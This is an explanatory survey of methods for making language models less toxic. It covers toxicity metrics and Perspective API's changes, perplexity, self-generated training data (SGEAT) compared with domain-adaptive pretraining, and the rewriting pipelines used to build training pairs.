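# Self-generated training data and unlikelihood losses for making language models less toxic

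## How toxic output and text quality are measured before any training

Detoxification means changing a language model, or the way it generates text, so that it produces toxic text less often. Toxic text is text that readers are likely to find rude, hateful or abusive. Developers have tried to reduce it by filtering training data, blocking lists of words and collecting human ratings. They can also have the model generate text, sort that text with an automatic classifier and use it to train the model further. The model is trained to imitate the acceptable text. Developers can also use the toxic text, with a loss function that lowers its probability, such as the unlikelihood loss.

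To know whether these methods work, a developer needs to measure how often the model produces toxic text and how well it predicts and writes ordinary text, before training and again afterward. Both measurements depend heavily on settings that a single reported score leaves out.

### How a model arrives at an insult

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. With logits z and a setting T called the temperature, the probability of token i is

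p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only three tokens could follow the prompt "My neighbour is a complete": "stranger" with a logit of 2, "mystery" with 1 and "idiot" with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At temperature 0.1, the probability of "stranger" is above 99.9%. The generating program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

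Sampling from the full vocabulary produces poor text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together carry a real chance of producing nonsense. Always choosing the most likely token led to repetition in 74% of passages from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model. The paper proposes nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and samples only from that set. With p = 0.9, "stranger" and "mystery" together reach 91%, so "idiot" is excluded and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. If "idiot" had started at 11%, it would have stayed in. A toxicity score therefore applies to a model only with the sampling settings used to measure it.

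The model learns these probabilities from human text. At each position, its cross-entropy loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to the actual next token (*Straight to the Gradient*, 2021). In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the human sentence continued with "stranger" and 2.41 if it continued with "idiot". Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If 9% of web sentences with this opening end in an insult, a model with the lowest possible loss gives the insult a probability of 9%.

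A language model can therefore produce abusive text simply by imitating its training data. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) examined the roughly 8 million web documents used to train GPT-2 and estimated that 4.3% of them, about 340,000, were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. They also tested the effect of training data directly. After further training on toxic web documents, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 77% of non-toxic prompts, up from 48%. Further training on the least toxic documents reduced the share to 23%. Some prompts led to toxic text from every model they tested. The non-toxic prompts among these often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of", which have many offensive completions in web text.

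### The prompts and the instrument

The same paper introduced the test that most later detoxification work uses. Its prompts come from the OpenWebText Corpus, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data built from pages linked on Reddit. Gehman and colleagues scored each sentence in the corpus for toxicity and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, because a random sample would have held very few toxic ones. They cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt and scored the halves separately. This produced 21,744 toxic prompts, with scores of 0.5 or more, and 77,272 non-toxic prompts. The prompts average about twelve tokens.

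Half of the sampled sentences scored as toxic in full, but only about 22,000 of the first halves did. So at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, are clean openings of toxic sentences. Many of the non-toxic prompts are harmless, but everyday sentences taken at random would make a milder test.

For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. Perspective API, a free online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, then gives each continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The prompt itself is not scored. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make others leave the conversation.

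Three members of the 2020 team judged 100 web documents themselves and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 passages written by GPT-2, agreement was 80% and the correlation was 0.65. The GPT-2 figures are the relevant ones for detoxification, but *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) cites the 88% to support the 0.5 threshold. Perspective also gives toxicity scores that are too high to text in some dialects and text that mentions minority groups, which distorts any average of its scores.

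Researchers also disagree about what a score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity, since Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a data set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, a mix that no real corpus resembles. In an even mix, a score of 0.9 would mean odds of nine to one that the text is toxic. Where only 4% of texts are toxic, the same score would mean odds of about three to eight by Bayes' rule, or a 27% chance. This assumes that the toxic texts are similar in both settings, and that the harmless ones are too. The scores can still rank two versions of a model, but they are weak as a literal count of offended readers.

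### Why the worst of 25 looks so bad

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose a test has two prompts with 25 continuations each. For "My neighbour is a complete", 22 continuations score below 0.5 and the other three score 0.55, 0.61 and 0.82. For "The library opens at", the highest score is 0.12. Expected maximum toxicity is (0.82 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.47. Toxicity probability is 50%, because one of the two prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. The toxic fraction is only 6%, because three of the 50 continuations were toxic. This is the main toxicity metric of HELM, a large public benchmark of language models.

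The gap between 6% and 50% comes from the number of continuations sampled per prompt. If each continuation independently has a probability q of being toxic, the probability that at least one of 25 is toxic is 1 − (1 − q)²⁵. A 3% risk per continuation therefore becomes 53%, and a 1% risk becomes 22%. With five continuations per prompt, as in HELM, the 3% risk would become only 14%.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) drew one continuation per prompt from the smallest GPT-2 and found that about 4.2% of those following non-toxic prompts crossed the toxicity threshold. If every prompt carried that same risk, 66% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 draws, but the 2020 measurement for this model was 48%. Differences in risk between prompts could explain the gap. If half the prompts carried a risk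 of 8.4% and the rest none, the average would still be 4.2%, but only 44% of prompts would produce a toxic continuation in 25 draws. The risk is probably concentrated in a minority of prompts, which a single average rate can't identify.

The metric also saturates. Cutting the risk of toxicity per continuation from 20% to 10% makes the output much cleaner but lowers toxicity probability only from 99.6% to 92.8%. On toxic prompts, where unmodified models commonly start near 90%, a useful improvement can barely change the score. Scoring the worst of 25 continuations is still a reasonable stress test, because a public system answers so many requests that its rare failures will happen, as long as nobody takes a score of 50% to mean that half of what the model writes is toxic.

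Temperature and the number of draws can affect measured toxicity more than the choice of model does. Saglam and Kalogerias tested GPT-2 Large on the same 1,199 provocative prompts under different settings and measured a toxicity probability of 63.9% with three draws at temperature 0.1, and 99.1% with 25 draws at temperature 1.

### Perplexity, in two directions

A model that answers every prompt with a full stop would score superbly on toxicity. Researchers therefore report perplexity next to it. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss:

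perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. If the last probability drops to 1/1000, perplexity rises to 20. A probability of zero makes it infinite. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) reported infinite perplexity for a method that banned a list of words.

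The formula serves two different measurements, which papers often print under the same three letters, PPL.

Validation perplexity measures how well the changed model predicts human-written text, and a rise means that its predictions have become worse. Wang and colleagues took the text from a held-out part of the training corpus, while *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) uses WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Validation perplexity does not measure how well the model's continuations read, because it involves no generated text.

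Output perplexity is measured by having a second, usually larger, model score text written by the model being evaluated. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-2 XL to score continuations from GPT-2 Large and reported 25.45 before any detoxification. High values suggest disjointed text, but very low values can indicate repetition, which is easy to predict. The result also depends on the scoring model. Saglam and Kalogerias found 4.13 for GPT-2 Large when GPT-2 XL scored its continuations and 5.07 when the newer Qwen3-14B scored the same ones. Their 4.13 and the 25.45 in *DExperts* come from the same pair of models with different prompts and temperatures, so output perplexities should not be compared across papers.

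A model can get better at predicting web text, as measured by perplexity, without producing less toxic output. Wang and colleagues tested five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same corpus. Validation perplexity fell from 17.76 for the smallest to 6.27 for the largest, but toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts stayed between 48% and 51%. One would expect this if the toxicity comes from the corpus.

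### An instrument that changed and is now closing

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective without version numbers that a paper could cite. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the original prompts with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored in the top quarter of the scale, about 5,000 still did.

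This distorted comparisons between methods. Researchers commonly copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and compared them with new scores for their own methods. Newer versions of Perspective tended to score the same text lower, which gave the new methods an unfair advantage. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the released continuations of one recently published method, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. In HELM, rescoring changed the toxic fraction of 13 of 37 models and moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd. They advise rescoring every text in a comparison at the same time and treating unreleased continuations as not comparable. Toxicity figures from before 2023 are best compared with the baseline in the same paper.

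Nobody will be able to follow that advice with Perspective after 31 December 2026, when the service ends, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw accepted requests for access or larger quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues, who surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 data sets. These scores remain a fixed reference for those snippets, but they don't cover text that models generate later.

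Papers from 2026 already show the field dispersing:

- *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) both score continuations with Detoxify, an open classifier that anyone can download and run. The former reports the average score over prompts, which is a much gentler summary than the worst of 25.
- *TriEval* (2026) has a language model act as judge, specifically to avoid a service that changes between versions.
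- Saglam and Kalogerias stayed with Perspective, reran every competing method for the sake of comparability and used Detoxify as a check. For untouched models the two classifiers gave similar levels.

Detoxify is the obvious replacement for anyone who wants continuity, since its training data came from Jigsaw's public competitions. It therefore also inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that its own documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. They also object that the model behind OpenAI's moderation service may change while the name stays the same, which repeats the old problem. They criticize Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable safety classifiers, for taking their definition of harm from a written policy, because the result then depends on who wrote the policy and whether they published it. For new work,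 they recommend human labels where possible, or else open classifiers with fixed versions, and full disclosure of the instructions given to any judge model.

If a developer selects training text with a classifier and then grades the trained model with the same one, any blind spot in the classifier affects both steps, and the grade cannot reveal the blind spot. Developers can easily end up with this arrangement when they use self-generated training data. Switching both steps to another classifier does not solve the problem. A second classifier for grading is easy to add, but it is only a partial check if both classifiers learned from the same labels.

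### Where untouched models start

The table gives toxicity before any detoxification. The third source, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026), uses prompts from another test collection, DecodingTrust. All rows rely on Perspective, but at different dates, so only rows from the same source can be compared directly.

| Model | Prompts | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Source |
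|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | Non-toxic | 0.51 | 48% | Gehman and colleagues |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | Non-toxic | 0.52 | 50% | Gehman and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Large | 10,000 non-toxic | 0.527 | 52.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Non-toxic (DecodingTrust) | 0.35 | 20.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Non-toxic (DecodingTrust) | 0.22 | 2.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
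| GPT-2 Large | 1,199 "challenging" | 0.912 | 99.1% | Saglam and Kalogerias |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,199 "challenging" | 0.589 | 63.7% | Saglam and Kalogerias |

Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, appears far less toxic than GPT-2 Large and probably is less toxic, but the choice of prompts explains part of the gap. These prompts were labeled "challenging" in 2020 because each had drawn an extremely toxic continuation from every model tested at the time, including the smallest GPT-2. GPT-2 Large, a close relative of that model, was bound to do badly on them.

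The toxicity probabilities that Zhang and colleagues report make sense as shares of prompts, which is the 2020 definition. Their text instead describes toxicity probability as the average toxicity score of the outputs. That cannot be right, because for toxic prompts they list a probability of 98.75% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84, and the average score cannot exceed the average of the maximum scores.

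Ordinary instruction training (further training to follow users' requests) already makes models less toxic. On non-toxic prompts, the instruction-trained Llama produces toxic text for 2.6% of prompts, compared with 20.3% for its base version. On toxic prompts, the share falls only from 98.75% to 62.79%, and for Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, from 99.5% to 79.26%. Models like these therefore have the most room to improve in how they continue text that is already toxic.

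## Training a model on its own filtered text

The most direct way to lower these numbers is to keep training the model on nontoxic text, with the same cross-entropy loss as before. This doesn't penalize any word directly, but because probabilities sum to 1, raising the probability of acceptable tokens lowers the probability of others. The developer's main decision is whether to get the acceptable text from the web or from the model itself.

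### The cleanest 2% of the web

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues a model's original training on a narrower body of text. Researchers had used it to adapt models to particular subjects, and Gehman and colleagues used it to adapt a model to non-toxic language. They ranked web documents by Perspective toxicity score and trained the smallest GPT-2 on the least toxic 2%, about 150,000 documents. Toxicity probability fell by more than half on non-toxic prompts, but only from 88% to 59% on toxic prompts. With no prompt, it fell from 33% to 9%.

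A model can therefore nearly stop producing toxic text unprompted and still produce it in response to some prompts. Gehman and colleagues suggested that the model may have memorized toxic passages, or that toxic examples are more salient in training and harder to unlearn. They also tried a lighter method, adding a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker to the start of training documents and then starting every prompt with the "non-toxic" marker. On non-toxic prompts, this reduced toxicity probability only from 48% to 44%.

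Later tests of DAPT found smaller gains. In the *DExperts* measurements, which Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) reprint in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, DAPT lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 52% to 36% but raised its output perplexity from 25.45 to 31.21. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) trained DAPT models on the cleanest 2% and the cleanest 5% of a corpus and tested them on the "challenging" prompts. Unmodified GPT-2 had a toxicity rate of nearly 40% on these prompts, and the best DAPT model reduced it by 27%, more than any other method tested.

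DAPT is also wasteful. To find its 150,000 documents, a developer has to score about 7.5 million.

### SGEAT, step by step

In 2022 Wang and colleagues replaced the web documents with text from the very model they wanted to detoxify. They named the method SGEAT, for Self-Generation Enabled domain-Adaptive Training. It has four steps:

1. Build prompts, or decide to use none.
2. Have the model write 100,000 documents of up to 1,000 tokens each, at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9.
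3. Score every document with Perspective and keep the least toxic half.
4. Fine-tune the model on the remaining 50,000 documents with ordinary cross-entropy, for three epochs (passes through the data).

The filter can be much milder than DAPT's because there is less to remove. Without a prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote documents with an average toxicity score of 0.12, and only 2.2% of them scored as toxic. Keeping the less toxic half lowered the average to 0.05.

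Wang and colleagues compared three ways to start the generated documents. The plain version has no prompt, only a start-of-document marker. For the hand-written version, they reversed Perspective's definition of toxicity to write a sentence introducing "kind, respectful, and reasonable" language, which they put in front of every document. For the augmented version, they took the least toxic quarter of the unprompted documents, cut each in half, and had the model continue each of the 25,000 first halves four times. This produces another 100,000 documents, so the augmented version needs about twice as much generated text.

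The table shows their results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model on all prompts, toxic and non-toxic together. "Score of the training text" is the filtered text's average toxicity score.

| Training text | Documents | Score of the training text | Toxicity probability | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | – | – | 59% | 10.18 |
| Jigsaw comments that people labeled clean | 144,000 | 0.17 | 61% | 11.51 |
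| DAPT, cleanest web text | 150,000 | 0.01 | 43% | 10.40 |
| SGEAT, hand-written prompt | 50,000 | 0.03 | 43% | 11.14 |
| SGEAT, no prompt | 50,000 | 0.05 | 38% | 11.22 |
| SGEAT, augmented | 50,000 | 0.03 | 37% | 11.19 |

Augmented SGEAT lowered toxicity probability by 22 percentage points and DAPT by 16, although DAPT used three times as many documents and cleaner ones. (The paper's abstract describes the SGEAT corpus as "1/3 smaller", which understates the difference.) But SGEAT raised validation perplexity by 1.01, compared with 0.22 for DAPT, so a developer who cares most about predicting human text would choose DAPT based on these results. Average accuracy on nine language tasks barely changed under any of these methods. Steering the same model with DExperts at generation time lowered toxicity probability to 18% but nearly doubled perplexity.

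A developer can also mix the text used for DAPT with the text used for augmented SGEAT. With half the documents from each source, expected maximum toxicity was 0.46 and perplexity 10.67, compared with 0.47 and 10.40 for DAPT alone and 0.43 and 11.19 for augmented SGEAT alone. The mixture avoided about two-thirds of SGEAT's increase in perplexity over DAPT but kept only a quarter of its reduction in toxicity.

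Augmented SGEAT was less effective on toxic prompts. It cut toxicity probability from 51% to 26% on non-toxic prompts, but only from 90% to 77% on toxic ones. The plain version did slightly better on toxic prompts, at 75%. This may be because the augmented documents all begin with exceptionally clean text, so the training data contain few examples of a toxic opening followed by an acceptable continuation.

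### Why clean text can still fail

The hand-written prompt produced very clean training data but the weakest result of the three designs, because the text was repetitive. Wang and colleagues found that 22% of the four-word sequences in its corpus were distinct, compared with 83% with no prompt and 85% in ordinary web text. One document from a hand-written prompt in question-and-answer form mostly repeats itself, including a sentence about how often the word "hey" appears. A corpus like this covers a small part of what the model can write, so training on it leaves the rest largely unchanged.

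In a more extreme test, Wang and colleagues had the model generate documents by continuing only the least toxic opening. These documents had an average toxicity score of 0.0004, far below that of any other corpus in the study, yet the model trained on them still had a toxicity probability of 52%.

The prompt's wording also mattered. Four prompts that described the text as using kind language all ended at 42% or 43%, but one stating that the text "does not contain" rude language ended at 62%, worse than no training at all. It probably backfired because it mentioned rude language. Before filtering, 6.6% of the documents it produced were toxic, three times the rate without a prompt. That cannot be the whole explanation, because after filtering, its documents had the same average score, 0.07, as those from the equivalent positive prompt, which reached 43%.

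Fine-tuning on the Jigsaw comments failed for a different reason. The comments come from a public data set for training toxicity classifiers, and human annotators labeled each one. Those labeled clean still had an average Perspective score of 0.17, compared with 0.12 for text the original model generated without a prompt, so fine-tuning pushed the model toward slightly more toxic text than it already wrote. The comments also differ in style from the original training corpus, which probably explains why they raised perplexity more than any other corpus in the table.

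### A check by human raters

In SGEAT, Perspective is used both to select the training text and to score the trained model's output, so any kind of toxicity it fails to detect is missed in both steps. Wang and colleagues therefore had 187 crowd workers rate 5,700 continuations from 19 models. For each prompt, they used the continuation that Perspective had scored as most toxic out of 25.

The workers' average toxicity ratings for the 1.3-billion-parameter model were 0.44 before training, 0.38 after DAPT and 0.36 after SGEAT. The corresponding Perspective scores were 0.57, 0.47 and 0.43. The ranking is the same, but SGEAT's reduction is 18% in the workers' ratings and 25% in Perspective's scores, and its lead over DAPT is 0.02 rather than 0.04. With only 300 prompts, a gap of 0.02 could easily be chance, but SGEAT did better than DAPT at all five model sizes, so the advantage is probably real,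 though smaller than Perspective's scores suggest.

### Why the model's own text works better

A little arithmetic shows what a filter does to self-generated text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i and fᵢ is that token's frequency in the training text, the slope of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to the token's logit is

pᵢ − fᵢ

Training raises the logit when the difference is negative and lowers it when the difference is positive.

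In the earlier example, the model continued "My neighbour is a complete" with "stranger" at 66.5%, "mystery" at 24.5% and "idiot" at 9.0%. If it trains on a huge number of its own unfiltered samples, drawn from the full vocabulary at temperature 1, the frequencies in the data equal the model's probabilities. Every difference between the two is then zero, and the model does not change. If a filter removes the samples ending in "idiot", "stranger" makes up 73.1% of the rest and "mystery" 26.9%. The differences become −0.066 for "stranger", −0.024 for "mystery" and +0.090 for "idiot", so training only lowers the probability of "idiot" and raises the other two.

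Clean web text would also contain no "idiot", but its other word frequencies would differ from the model's. If "stranger" and "mystery" each appeared half the time, the differences would be +0.165 for "stranger", −0.255 for "mystery" and +0.090 for "idiot". The difference for "idiot" is the same as before, but most of the change is now an unrelated shift from "stranger" to "mystery". This would explain why SGEAT reduces toxicity more per document. It would also explain why DAPT raises perplexity less, since the unrelated shift is toward human text, and validation perplexity is measured on human text.

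The same holds for whole documents. If the filter keeps a share K of the samples, the loss is lowest when the new probability of each acceptable document x is

p_new(x) = p(x) / K

and the probability of every rejected document is zero. With K = 1/2, each acceptable document becomes twice as likely. A developer could get the same distribution without any training by discarding rejected samples whenever the model generates text. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this, with up to four attempts per prompt and Perspective as the judge. Toxicity probability fell to 39% and perplexity did not change, but generation took up to four times as long.

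The researchers give two reasons for SGEAT's efficiency. The first is that self-generated text covers the "high-density regions" of the model's output, meaning the texts it is most likely to write, so training acts where it matters. As evidence, they report that the untouched model has a perplexity of 5.98 on the SGEAT corpus and 7.93 on web text. This confirms that the model predicts its own text more easily, which nucleus sampling almost guarantees by removing unlikely tokens. It does not show that predictability causes the detoxification. The corpus generated from the single cleanest opening also came from the same model, yet it barely helped. Any benefit from training on likely text therefore seems to depend on covering many kinds of it.

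Another reason to train on self-generated documents is exposure bias. During ordinary training, a model predicts each token from human-written text. When it generates, it predicts from its own text, so an odd word early on can lead to a context unlike anything in the training data, where its predictions are less reliable. Filtered self-generated documents add examples of such contexts followed by acceptable text.

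Wang and colleagues trained their smallest model, with 126 million parameters, on SGEAT documents from the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.56 to 0.41, compared with 0.39 when the small model trained on its own documents and 0.44 after DAPT. Self-generated text therefore has an advantage of 0.05 over web text, and 0.03 of it remains when the text comes from the larger model, so at most 0.02 depends on the text being the model's own. Exposure bias would produce this order, but so would the high-density explanation, because the small model also assigns the highest probability to its own documents. Separating the two explanations would require human-written text that is as predictable to the model as its own.

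In *UniDetox* (2025), Lu, Isonuma and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on its own unfiltered, unsteered samples as a baseline for a method that trains on text from a steered model. On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech, toxicity probability as measured by Detoxify fell from 53% to 48%. This small gain could be due to exposure bias, to sampling that favored likely tokens, or to a sample too small to represent everything the model can write. Output perplexity fell from 17.28 to 15.71 and the variety of word pairs also dropped, which suggests that the model had become more predictable.

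Lu and colleagues then trained other models on the same GPT-2 samples. Toxicity probability fell from 60% to 46% for Falcon-7B but only from 58% to 57% for LLaMA2-7B. For OPT-6.7B, it fell from 82% to 59% on prompts about disability. The samples thus worked better on Falcon and OPT than on GPT-2 XL, which had generated them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's own text is especially good at detoxifying it. Training on the samples also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about four points for LLaMA2 and five for Falcon.

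### Larger models, more data and adapters

The five models that Wang and colleagues tested started out about equally toxic, but the larger ones were harder to detoxify. In the table, SGEAT refers to the augmented version.

| Parameters | Toxicity probability: untouched | After DAPT | After SGEAT | Validation perplexity: untouched | After DAPT | After SGEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 17.76 | 17.97 | 19.55 |
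| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 13.18 | 13.33 | 14.39 |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10.18 | 10.40 | 11.19 |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 7.86 | 8.12 | 8.91 |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 6.27 | 7.32 | 7.86 |

SGEAT reduced toxicity by 27 percentage points in the smallest model and 16 in the largest. It also raised perplexity, by 10% in the smallest model and 25% in the largest.

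Wang and colleagues tried both more data and more passes through the same data on the 530-billion-parameter model. Doubling the training set to 100,000 documents lowered toxicity probability from 43% to 41% and left perplexity nearly unchanged, at 7.92. Going from three epochs to five lowered it more, to 39%, but perplexity rose to 9.63 and average task accuracy fell from 62.6% to 58.8%. Toxicity drops steeply in the first epoch with little increase in perplexity, then levels off while perplexity keeps rising. They recommend stopping after three epochs.

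They also tested whether it helps to leave most of the model alone. An adapter is a small trainable module inside each layer of a frozen model. It compresses the layer's output h to fewer dimensions, expands it again and adds the result to h:

h + W_up · f(W_down · h)

Here W_up and W_down are the new weights and f is a simple nonlinear function. The added term starts near zero, so the model at first behaves as it did without the adapter. Adding one adapter with 1,024 compressed dimensions to each of the largest model's 105 layers would add about 4.4 billion parameters, less than 1% of the model's size.

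Adapters had no clear benefit for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. With DAPT, toxicity probability was 45% using adapters and 43% using full fine-tuning, and perplexity was practically the same. At 530 billion parameters, adapters preserved more of the model's quality at about the same toxicity. SGEAT with adapters had a toxicity probability of 41%, a perplexity of 7.22 and a task accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 43%, 7.86 and 62.6% for SGEAT with full fine-tuning. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.46 for both. Adapter training freezes the original weights, which prevents them from drifting, and drift may do more damage in a large model.

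Prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors placed in front of the input, did worse, with toxicity probabilities of 48% to 50% on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues adjusted even fewer parameters, changing only the bias terms, the constants added inside each layer, while the model was generating. On GPT-2 Large they reported a toxicity probability of 18.9% and an output perplexity of 22.64, better than the unmodified model's 25.45. But they copied DAPT's 36% toxicity probability from the 2021 measurements, so part of their improvement over DAPT may come from changes in Perspective.

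Developers who train a model from scratch can instead add instructions about toxicity to the original training text, as *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) does. For a model with 357 million parameters, this reduced toxicity probability by 60% and raised perplexity by 0.85%, compared with 38% and 9% for SGEAT. The SGEAT numbers again come from the earlier paper, so the comparison is imperfect, though measuring each model against its own baseline helps. Leaving toxic documents out of the original training text reduced toxicity probability by only 16%.

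### Newer models and narrower output

Wang and colleagues relied on Perspective for filtering. *Leashing the Inner Demons*, also from 2022, proposed a way for a model to detoxify itself without an outside classifier or a large extra corpus. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) tested that idea on recent instruction-trained models in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*. Each model rewrites its own toxic output, and the training loss compares the toxic original with the rewrite, so the method is related to SGEAT but does not replicate it.

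Training on text generated from 20,000 ToxiGen prompts reduced the share of toxic outputs on another 4,000 prompts from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Training the same models on ParaDetox, a set of human rewrites, reduced it to 27.8% for Llama and 33.6% for Qwen. With the generated text, MMLU accuracy held steady for Llama and rose from 60.5% to 63.2% for Qwen. ParaDetox lowered it for both.

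These results are weaker support for self-generated data than they appear, because the self-generated text came from the same kind of prompts as the test and the human rewrites did not. Zhang, Jiang and Zou made a fairer comparison and found a smaller difference. They built two training sets for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from the same 6,000 prompts. Training on the model's own rewrites lowered the toxic share from 26.8% to 11.4%, while a competing method that used outside tools to find and rewrite toxic passages lowered it to 14.4%.

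Models trained on generated text may also produce a narrower range of output. Nucleus sampling leaves out the least likely tokens at every step, so training on the sampled text makes them even less likely, whether or not they are toxic. SGEAT's effect on perplexity is consistent with this. Perplexity rose by 0.91 on the cleanest tenth of the validation text, nearly as much as the 1.01 on the full set, so the model did not become worse only at predicting toxic text.

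Newer experiments measure the variety of the output directly. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a Qwen2.5 model rewrite a corpus of hate speech and trained other models on the result. GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability fell from 54% to 18%, but the variety of word pairs in its output fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22. Variety fell by about as much for LLaMA2-7B. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the output may have become more conservative and template-like.

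The loss of variety did not come from the rewritten corpus, at least by this measure, because its word pairs were slightly more varied than the original's. The loss also did not depend on successful detoxification. With a simpler rewriting method, toxicity probability fell only to 48%, but variety still dropped to 0.30. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of text may be enough to cause much of the loss.

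## Having models find and rewrite toxic passages to make training pairs

A toxicity filter keeps or discards whole documents. If a document opens with an insult and then continues politely, the filter will often discard the polite part too. This may add to SGEAT's weakness on toxic prompts. A developer can instead have a model rewrite the toxic passages.

Rewriting also produces training pairs, each with a toxic text and an acceptable text that means roughly the same thing. If training lowers the probability of "My neighbour is an idiot" and raises that of "The library opens at nine", the model could learn to avoid the subject of neighbours altogether. If the acceptable text is instead "My neighbour is a difficult man", the two texts share a subject and most of their words, so training mainly makes the insult less likely.

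### The pull of a toxic prompt

In *Detoxify Language Model Step-by-Step*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how a toxic prompt affects the text that follows it. They used an embedding model to turn each prompt and its continuation into vectors of numbers, then used the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as a similarity score. A score of 1 means that the two texts have the same meaning according to the embedding model.

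For GPT-2 XL and Meta's LLaMA-7B, continuations became more toxic as the prompt became more toxic and as their meaning stayed closer to the prompt's. A method that only suppresses toxic words therefore tends to push the model off topic. Most continuations from the unmodified models had scores between 0.4 and 0.8 for similarity to the prompt. With DExperts and GeDi, two methods that steer a model during generation, most scores fell between 0.2 and 0.6. SGEAT's output stayed fluent and on topic, but it still became more toxic as the prompt did.

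When the researchers then masked the toxic words in the prompts, the same models wrote much safer text, especially in continuations close to the prompt's meaning. They therefore designed a method in which a model first cleans the prompt and then continues from the clean version. They revised it in 2024 under the name Context-aware Model self-Detoxification (CMD).

### Making CMD's training data

CMD trains a model on written-out examples of this procedure. Tang and colleagues built the examples from 10,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The steps below follow one mild prompt, "My neighbour is a complete idiot who never", with invented scores.

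1. **Detect.** A small classifier called Segment-CNN scores short segments of the prompt and flags those at or above 0.3. "My neighbour", "is a" and "who never" all score below 0.05, and "complete idiot" scores 0.86.
2. **Mask and refill.** A program replaces the flagged segment with a blank. GENIUS, a model built to fill gaps in text, proposes "total fool", which is still toxic, and then "difficult man", which passes. The clean prompt is "My neighbour is a difficult man who never".
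3. **Continue.** The model that will later receive the training continues the clean prompt. It first writes "shuts his stupid mouth" and then "returns the tools he borrows".
4. **Score the candidates.** Perspective rejects the first continuation as toxic. The second is harmless, and a similarity check confirms that it fits the prompt. Refills and continuations get up to five attempts each, and the program discards text that still fails.
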